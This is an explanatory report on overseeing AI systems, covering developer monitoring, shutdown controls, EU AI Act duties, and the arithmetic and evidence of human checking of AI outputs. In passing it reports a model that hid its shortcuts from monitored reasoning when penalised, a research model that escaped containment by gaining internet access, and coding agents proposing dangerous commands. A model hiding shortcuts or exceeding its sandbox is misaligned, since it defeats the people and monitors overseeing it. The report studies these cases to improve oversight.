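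A correction can also hide a fault. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

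Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The mistake is easy to make. Anthropic also accidentally trained on the written reasoning in a fraction of its runs, which it traced to several faulty settings.

Suppose the hiring tool gave a short explanation with each score, and its developer penalised it for mentioning career gaps. Recruiters would stop seeing the words "career gap", but applicants with gaps might still lose 15 points. Removing employment dates from the input is a better fix, although the tool might still infer a gap from a graduation year and a stated "eight years of experience". The developer would need to vary those details too when retesting the tool.

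### Shutdown

To stop a system, someone needs a reason, the authority to act and a control that works. OpenAI had trouble stopping a training run on 20 September 2026, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

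NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failed stop caused confusion about whether the run was supposed to stop at all. Detection had worked well, but a broken control and people's uncertainty about what to do about it caused the delay.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The company also built a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

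The system, called Control Room, must authorise a research job each time the job needs output from a model. Once Control Room receives a stop order, it refuses authorisation (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*), so the shutdown does not rely on the job's own code. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks every request.

The 35 seconds start when OpenAI's *Control Room* receives a decision to intervene, so the system does not speed up the decision itself. In some cases, OpenAI avoids that delay by letting its monitors send the stop order themselves, but a false alarm can then interrupt useful work. In other cases, it helps to settle in advance who decides. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a plan in which developers agree before release on what counts as a warning sign and who does what when one appears.

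Shutting down a product that customers depend on is harder than stopping a research run. If the hiring tool's developer switches it off, firms with hundreds of unread applications will want it back the same day. The firms need a fallback, such as reading applications without scores for a week. A shutdown also doesn't help applicants the firms have already rejected.

### The AI Act's duties after release

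Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act turn parts of this sequence into legal duties for providers of high-risk systems. Article 72 requires *post-market monitoring*, in which the provider actively and systematically collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the act. The provider needs a written plan, and the effort should be proportionate to the risks. The data can come from deployers, who must also monitor the system and inform the provider under Article 26, or from other sources.

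Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

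The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so. The normal limit is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if time is short.

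The provider must also investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause until it has informed the authorities. A developer that discovers the career-gap penalty and wants to retrain the tool immediately should therefore report first and keep a copy of the old version.

It is hard to tell whether the penalty for career gaps counts as a serious incident. EU law does not protect people with career gaps as such, but it prohibits indirect discrimination at work, so the penalty could qualify if it falls mainly on women or disabled people and the employer cannot justify it. The developer would have to test for this before it knew whether it had anything to report.

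The deadlines also start only once the provider becomes aware of a problem. If the 15-day limit had applied to the false police tip, Anthropic would have met it, because it told the police within two weeks of finding the tip. By then the tip was more than eleven weeks old. Article 72 is supposed to prevent such delays by requiring providers to look for problems, so the quality of the monitoring plan probably matters more than the reporting deadline.

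Both articles concern high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems. The three companies' cases involved general-purpose models, mostly in training or testing, which the act covers separately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to the act's rules for general-purpose models and to a Californian law. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. The Business Times reported that US officials announced, on the day of Anthropic's October report, that AI companies must now notify the parties affected by security incidents.

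### What developers cannot see

The companies found most of these faults in their own records, but a developer may have no records to search once its system runs on someone else's computers. This is normal for models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone can copy and run locally. The developer gets no logs from those copies and cannot switch them off. A firm that installs the hiring tool on its own servers may also send back no records unless the contract requires it. Article 72 has a similar gap, because its monitoring duty does not cover the sensitive operational data of police and other law enforcement bodies.

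Even with full logs, the developer can see the scores but not how deployers use them. One firm might treat a 52 as a reason to read the application closely, while another rejects everyone below 60 without opening the file. The same penalty does far more damage at the second firm, but the two firms look identical in the developer's data.

The developer also does not normally hear from affected people. Its records include a two-year gap in the applicant's work history, but not the fact that the applicant was looking after their father. User reports can supply some of this information, but only if a recruiter knows it and passes it on.

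The developer has the most trouble finding out how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Firms can tell it how well the people they hired are doing, but an applicant whom the tool wrongly marked down is never hired or rated, and so never appears as an error. The developer could ask its customers to interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants and hire the good ones, which would show how often the tool is wrong about them, but it cannot make customers agree to this.

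## User oversight: when checking an AI's output reduces errors

A recruiter who checks a hiring tool's scores can catch mistakes that the tool's developer never sees, but can also change scores that were right. Whether checking reduces errors overall depends on how often the tool is wrong and how well the recruiter can spot its mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no decision

Suppose the tool recommends either "interview" or "reject" for each applicant, and one of the two is right. Three numbers determine how many final decisions are wrong:

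- the *error rate*, e, is the share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong;
- the *catch rate*, h, is the share of those wrong recommendations that the recruiter corrects;
- the *false override rate*, f, is the share of the tool's right recommendations that the recruiter wrongly changes.

The errors that the recruiter misses make up e(1 − h) of all decisions. The right recommendations that the recruiter spoils make up (1 − e)f. Adding them gives the final error rate:

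e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without a recruiter, the error rate would be e. Checking helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, which means that eh must be larger than (1 − e)f. Rearranging this gives the condition

h/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations the tool makes for every wrong one. The recruiter has to be at least that many times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one.

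Suppose a recruiter catches half of an AI tool's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct recommendations. If the tool is wrong on 200 of 1,000 applicants, the recruiter corrects 100 of those errors but also wrongly changes 40 of the 800 correct recommendations. That leaves 140 wrong decisions, so checking cuts the error rate from 20% to 14%.

Now suppose the developer improves the tool until it is wrong only 5% of the time. The same recruiter corrects 25 of its 50 errors but wrongly changes 47 or 48 of its 950 correct recommendations. The final error rate is 7.25%, which is lower than before the improvement but higher than the tool's 5% error rate without the recruiter.

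This recruiter is ten times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one, so checking reduces errors only if the tool is wrong more than about 9% of the time. Checking would reduce errors for a tool that is wrong 20% of the time, but add errors for one that is wrong 5% of the time. For a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, the recruiter would have to be 99 times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one just to break even.

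Better systems are therefore harder to improve by checking, even if the checker is equally skilled, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. The checker may also catch a smaller share of the errors, because the remaining ones may be harder to spot and people pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right. But people who trust a good system may also leave more of its correct outputs alone, which would help. If the error rate were 5% and the recruiter still caught half the errors, breaking even would require reducing wrong overrides to about 2.6% of correct outputs.

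The formula treats every error as equally bad, which is often unrealistic. Suppose the recruiter checks only rejections, and 5% of 1,000 rejections are wrong. The recruiter rescues 25 good applicants and gives interviews to 47 or 48 weak ones. Total errors go up, but a firm short of staff might accept the extra interviews to find 25 good candidates. In this example, checking is worthwhile if losing a good applicant is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a wasted interview, and the applicants would probably consider it much worse than that.

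The formula also assumes that changing a wrong output makes it right, which is guaranteed only when there are two options. If the tool gives scores from 0 to 100, the recruiter may notice that 52 is too low and replace it with 90 when the right score was 67.

Finally, error rates can differ widely between groups, which a single overall rate doesn't show. If half of the tool's rejections of people with career gaps are wrong, even an unskilled recruiter will reduce errors by overturning wrong rejections more often than right ones. If the firm knows that the tool penalizes career gaps, carefully checking 50 of these applications could reduce errors more than checking all 1,000 applications.

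### Sensitivity and suspicion

The catch rate and the false override rate tend to rise and fall together, since a recruiter who becomes more suspicious will change more recommendations, both wrong and correct. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present. Here the signal is an error in the system's output. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs. *Response bias* is how readily the person reports an error for a given amount of evidence.

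The usual measure of sensitivity, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out for visual tasks, is

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A recruiter with a catch rate of 50% and a false override rate of 5% has a d′ of about 1.6. Other combinations give the same d′, so recruiters who are equally good at recognising errors can override at very different rates. The figures below are worked examples for three such recruiters, using the standard assumption that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width.

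| Recruiter | Catch rate | False override rate | Final errors if the tool is wrong 20% of the time | Final errors if the tool is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to override | 20% | 0.6% | 16.5% | 4.6% |
| In between | 50% | 5% | 14% | 7.25% |
| Suspicious | 80% | 21% | 20.9% | 21.0% |

The suspicious recruiter catches the most errors but gets the worst results. With the better tool, only the reluctant recruiter outperforms it, and only slightly. A manager who tells staff to be more sceptical without making errors easier to recognise may therefore cause more wrong decisions. The same instruction could help staff who had been accepting nearly everything from a poor tool.

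People also adjust their threshold according to what they stand to gain or lose, so a recruiter who has to justify every override may wait for stronger evidence before making one. Raising sensitivity is a different task from shifting the threshold. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, note that overseers can miss relevant cues because of a badly designed interface, too little time, or a lack of training, attention or motivation.

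A recommendation can also change how much evidence a person considers sufficient. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about analysts and warns that two systems can lead to the same overall performance but different patterns of error. A firm that measured only the share of correct decisions could not tell whether its recruiters were missing errors or creating them.

Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors, along with inaccurate ones. To measure how well a person detects unfairness, someone first has to choose a standard for it. If a recruiter cancels an AI's penalty for a career gap, the change may count as a false override when the standard is the managers' ratings, but as a caught error when the standard is equal treatment. The firm could therefore report a good or bad catch rate for the same recruiter, depending on the standard it chose.

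### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To make different tasks comparable, the analysis used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

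On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination did better than both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as the recruiter does.

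Two of the experiments show the difference clearly, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they rejected its correct answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. In the other, people classified images of birds. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, even if they never rejected a correct answer.

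Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion. If so, a firm should want its best recruiters to check the tool. Checking would also become less useful as systems become better at the task than the people who check them, even apart from the effect of errors becoming rare.

If a firm could let the tool decide alone, it should compare a recruiter using the tool against the tool alone. If the law or the firm's own values require a person to decide, the comparison with an unaided person is more relevant, and by that measure the AI usually helped.

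The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

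Strikingly, the pattern held despite such a large change in the technology. But the 171 results are a small part of the total, and the experiments that measured the AI alone may differ from those that did not. The results also varied widely, and many of the tasks involved a person and an AI producing something together instead of the person checking a finished output. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Peer review takes time, so many of the systems in these papers are probably weaker than the ones people use now.

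*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives figures closer to a catch rate and a false override rate. It combines ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether a suspect would be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time.

In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person's first judgment was wrong. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of these cases, so they kept a wrong answer in about 14% of all cases. In another 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person's first judgment was right. People kept their own answer in 80% of these, or about 10% of all cases.

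If people never changed their minds when they already agreed with the AI, this implies a catch rate of about 45% and a false override rate of about 18%. The ratio of the two is 2.5, but at this error rate it would need to be above 3.3 for checking to reduce errors. So on average the AI would have made fewer errors alone, although people with advice did better than the AI in some of the datasets. Berger and colleagues conclude that people relied on advice too little and could not distinguish good advice from bad well enough.

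### Following wrong advice

Physicians can keep trusting a wrong AI classification even when they have enough evidence to recognize the error. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

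The classification was unrelated to the drug's effect. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both.

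The physicians' rating for the "low sensitivity" patients was almost exactly right, but their treatment decisions still harmed that group. They left about 44 of every 100 of these patients untreated. At the experiment's recovery rates, that means about 22 fewer recoveries per 100 patients than if they had treated everyone, compared with about five fewer in the other group.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, when the correct answer was zero. These overestimates cannot all be attributed to the AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and no group of physicians worked without the labels. But the labels did cause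 the difference between the two ratings.

The physicians' behaviour may have been more reasonable than it looks. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors had no knowledge of the disease that they could use to question the AI's label. They also didn't know whether anyone had tested the AI. Still, it is worrying that the results of 60 patients changed their minds so little, and the recruiter doesn't even get such results for rejected applicants.

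People may be more willing to accept some wrong outputs from a machine than from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a mark of 5 out of 10 on one piece of student work. Half read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with only one correct, which deserved a 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct.

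When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.38 points away from the fair mark, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, which Goulas and colleagues report as a 22% larger error in the AI group. When the mark was too high, the label made no statistically significant difference.

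The 22% figure is easy to misread. Leaving the mark at 5 would have meant an error of three points, so teachers in both groups corrected roughly half of the error. Most of the remaining error also occurred when teachers thought a colleague had done the marking. The AI label somewhat strengthened their existing tendency to stay close to the first mark, and only for students who deserved a higher one.

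This result is a concern for the hiring tool, because its penalty for career gaps also makes scores too low. In the Greek experiment, the effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. A firm shouldn't assume that its most technically confident recruiters will be best at correcting the tool.

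### Rejecting right advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them, sometimes at their own expense. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports this finding from a large experiment on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, as a stand-in for a job. They also decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender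 and nationality.

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had recommendations from the fair AI and a third from the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI than they did by deciding themselves. Even when the AI gave one applicant an overall grade two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Participants with an AI earned no more than those without one.

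Overseers followed the fair AI and the generic AI to the same extent, even though the researchers had warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, reports that overseers were "just as likely" to follow either kind. They followed both rather loosely, though the summary's wording could suggest that they obeyed both.

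The warning did not make participants better at distinguishing a discriminatory recommendation from a fair one. Participants using the generic AI favoured men over women, whereas those without AI slightly favoured women. They probably still discriminated less than the AI would have alone, because they followed its recommendations only loosely.

The choice of standard matters here too. The generic hiring model predicted applicants' results with 91% accuracy and the fair model with 85%, in tests on the data the researchers had used to develop them. Someone who tried to avoid discrimination by rejecting the generic model's advice might therefore predict less accurately and earn less, even though they were doing what a human overseer is supposed to do.

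Physicians can also fail to benefit from a good system. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access may have gained little partly because they asked poor questions and so never saw the model's better answers. The trial is therefore weaker evidence than the hiring experiment that people reject correct advice, because participants in the hiring experiment were shown the recommendation.

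### Correcting selectively

A person can also correct errors selectively, in line with their own bias, without leaving more errors overall. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 200 applicants, 100 who took a year off to travel and 100 who had been ill. A recruiter who admires travellers and worries about sick leave might correct 80 of the errors affecting travellers and 20 of the others. This recruiter catches 50% of the errors, the same as one who corrects half in each group, but leaves four times as many people who had been ill wrongly rejected as travellers.

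Before making any choices, participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment said which kinds of applicants they preferred. German and Italian participants each preferred applicants of their own nationality. Participants' stated preferences about gender and nationality influenced whom they chose, with or without an AI.

The fair AI reduced gender bias in participants' choices but not nationality bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI partly to favour applicants they liked, and followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. An employer could therefore buy a tool that ignores nationality and still make biased hires.

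Participants were still biased when they used an AI, but their preferences influenced their choices no more than they did without one. This was reassuring because the researchers had worried that people might use a fair AI's grades as a neutral starting point and then discriminate more precisely.

People may correct an AI's errors selectively because they follow their employer's preferences, even if they have no personal dislike of anyone. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's perspective, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. If a firm's managers dislike career gaps, a loyal recruiter may correct the tool's other mistakes but let it wrongly penalize applicants for those gaps.

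In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a hiring experiment on biased algorithms, participants who noticed the bias rated algorithms more negatively, especially on fairness. Noticing the bias may not have caused the lower ratings, since people who already distrusted algorithms may have looked harder for a bias.

### The limits of laboratory tasks

These experiments can isolate the effect of an AI's advice, which is difficult in a real office. To do so, they remove many workplace conditions that make oversight easier or harder.

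One of these is extra information. The Joint Research Centre deliberately gave its AI models only details that the professionals could also see. Real recruiters can find out more, and the professionals thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation. Greek teachers made a similar point about pupils with learning difficulties or troubled families. Experiments without such details may underestimate what a well-informed user can do, although people may also overestimate how much their impressions add.

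Other simplifications probably make people seem better at checking than they would be at work. The Greek teachers checked only one exercise, with the correct answers already marked, so they didn't have to find the error after hours of marking. They also had little at stake, as the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. A tired teacher with 30 essays left might accept more of the AI's marks, though one who has to face the student's parents might check more carefully.

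Errors are also far more common in most experiments than they would be in a good system. Every mark in the Greek study was wrong, so the study measured how much of an error teachers corrected but not how often they would have changed a correct mark. Without that false override rate, we can't tell whether the same teachers would improve a real marking system. The physicians likewise saw only a worthless classification. If everyone in these experiments had overridden the AI, oversight would have looked completely successful, even if the same people would also have overridden a perfect system.

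While the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that the law should require randomised trials of human oversight for each high-risk use. A trial of the hiring tool could randomly assign applications to the tool alone or to the tool with a recruiter. As with the developer's own checks, the firm would have to interview some rejected applicants to learn which rejections were mistakes.

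## User oversight at work: officials, insurers and people supervising AI agents

Unlike researchers running an experiment, employers rarely know the right answer to each case. Records from job centres, courts and insurers can show how often people changed a system's output or how long they spent on it, but usually not whether those people were right. The records do show the effects of caseloads, supervisors and paperwork.

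### How workplaces arrange users' checks

In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) describe 20 AI systems that organisations were using. They interviewed people who build, run or maintain the systems and worked with them to draw a flowchart of each process. They then sorted the systems by whether a person could affect the final output.

| Level | What happens to the AI's output | Systems | Example |
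|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | It becomes final, and nobody can change it | 4 | A tool that reports on the physical risks of people over 65, based on a video of them exercising |
| Conditionally autonomous | It becomes final if it passes a set check; otherwise a person decides | 4 | A tool that assesses insurance claims |
| Human-approved | A person accepts it, rejects it, or changes the input and tries again | 5 | A tool that makes recommendations on loan applications |
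| Human-led | A person may use it in a larger piece of work | 7 | A tool that flags anomalies in CT scans for a radiologist |

Even an autonomous system may include a human check at an earlier step. In the exercise tool, a physiotherapist looks at an animation of the person's movements and can ask for a new recording if the quality is poor. But nobody checks the risk report that a second AI model then produces.

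The insurance tool automatically denies a simple claim if its confidence in the denial is above a threshold set by the insurer. A claims analyst decides the rest, and customers can appeal either way. This leaves analysts more time for doubtful cases, but means no analyst sees the errors the tool makes with high confidence. A hiring tool that had learned to penalise career gaps, for example, might give low scores with high confidence.

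All four autonomous systems were legally regulated, which suggests that they carried some risk, yet they had the least human oversight. Perhaps the organisations treated legal compliance as a substitute for a human check, though four systems are too few to tell. Many organisations had bought their AI from another company, which made faults harder to trace. Some interviewees realised only halfway through the interview that their system contained more than one AI model.

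Jorgensen and colleagues warn that their repository cannot show whether any of this oversight works. They could not verify what people told them, and they found participants largely through their own networks, so the counts show which arrangements exist but not how common each one is.

### Poland's job centres

Polish job centres used a profiling tool from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third went into the third group, which in practice received almost nothing.

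The tool calculated the result from the answers to 24 questions. Eight of the answers, such as the person's age, sex and time out of work, came from existing records. A counsellor filled in the rest after an interview and could then change the group that the tool had assigned.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that counsellors changed the software's result in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. To change a result, they had to write a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also warned them that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

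The counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most about 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer.

Many counsellors didn't trust the tool, so the 0.58% isn't clear evidence of automation bias. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the tool but reluctant to override it. Some worked around it instead.

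Counsellors could affect the score through the answers they chose, which the software did not count as overrides. They had to choose from 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, and the list didn't include homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor would tick "too much competition" for a homeless person if the main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Another would ask more questions to find out whether a listed reason, such as poor health, also applied.

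A counsellor could use this freedom to help someone or to act on a prejudice. Unemployed people could not easily object, because the ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers and there was no procedure for appealing the result. AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas the computer's result effectively determined the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

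Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination, since single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third group. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work. The government withdrew the system after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) explain in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that the ruling rested on procedural data protection grounds, because the government rather than parliament had decided what personal data the tool could use.

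### Why an override rate does not measure quality

An override rate includes both the errors that people catch and the correct outputs that they wrongly change, so it is of little use unless the system's error rate is also known. If the Polish tool put one person in ten in the wrong group, the counsellors corrected at most 5.8% of its errors, even if every recorded change was right. If the tool was wrong about only one person in 150, the same changes could have corrected 87% of its errors.

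A high override rate is just as ambiguous. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail, the conditions for releasing a defendant before trial. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), a study of more than a million criminal cases there, found that judges changed their bail decisions significantly at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. The law led to only a small increase in releases, while missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

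How often the judges disagreed with the tool does not show whether they were ignoring good advice or correcting a poor tool's mistakes. A court finds out whether a released defendant commits a crime, but it never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

A technical fault in a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to get around this problem. The tool scored reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 to help call screeners decide which to investigate. For a time it miscalculated some of its inputs, so the screeners saw some wrong scores without being told. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out what the scores should have been and found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override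 it.

This is some of the best evidence that user oversight can work outside a laboratory. The screeners were doing their normal jobs, and they disagreed with the scores more often when they had reason to. The evidence doesn't show that they caught every faulty score, and the corrected scores were only estimates of risk.

The screeners probably did well because they knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the case. Needing a supervisor's approval didn't stop them, whereas having to write a justification seems to have discouraged the Polish counsellors. Paperwork may matter less when people have the time and information to be confident that the system is wrong.

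### Insurance denials and review times

The time people spend on each output can show whether they could have checked it, even when nobody knows which outputs were wrong. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's software compared the patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company accepted for it. Many people wouldn't call such fairly simple automation AI. A doctor then signed off on the denials, often in batches. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said the process speeds up payment for routine care.

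A very short average review time would mean that most patients had no real review, even if the doctor spent the time unevenly, studying a few files carefully and approving the rest in bulk. A longer average would be much weaker evidence that the doctor did review the files, because the doctor could have spent the time waiting for a page to load.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. A California law that took effect in 2025 requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna's doctors were already licensed, so that rule alone would have changed little. The law also requires the clinician to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, which is hard to do when spending 1.2 seconds on a case.

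In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational for an official to defer to a system. Spatola also describes experiments in which people came to rely more on an AI that gave them direct answers. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. If the same happens in a public office, a tool could seem successful for months because cases move faster, while the staff become less able to catch its mistakes.

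### The strike on a school in Minab

Unchecked errors can do the most damage in military targeting, which is also where outsiders can find out the least. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

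A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on the school. The public also does not know what the system recommended or what the people who approved the strike knew. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful person relying on it might have made the same mistake. Although the outcome was serious, the case is so far weak evidence about automation bias.

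### Permission requests from AI agents

An AI agent is harder to check than a tool that produces one score, because it may take hundreds of actions before it finishes. The person using it can set limits in advance, approve individual actions, interrupt the agent while it works, or review the result. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were among the first to use agents heavily.

Coding agents often work in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files they can change and whether they can use the internet. When an agent needs to go beyond those limits, it asks for permission. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users of the company's coding agent, Codex, can approve an action once or approve all actions of that type for the session.

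A programmer might ask an agent to make the hiring tool run faster. The agent might then ask to install a software package, then to run a script, then to delete a folder of old results. The first two requests may be harmless, but the folder could hold the only record of how last year's version scored applicants. After clicking "approve" all morning, the programmer may allow the deletion without checking what is in the folder.

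Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they examine plans more closely, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

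A test with planted errors is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

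The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is strong evidence that repeatedly asking people for permission doesn't make them careful.

But the testers may have been less cautious than usual because they were working in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the automated check the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many safe ones the testers and the automated check would wrongly block.

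Anthropic compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The difference is in the same direction, but users chose their own settings, and people who approve actions by hand may be doing different work.

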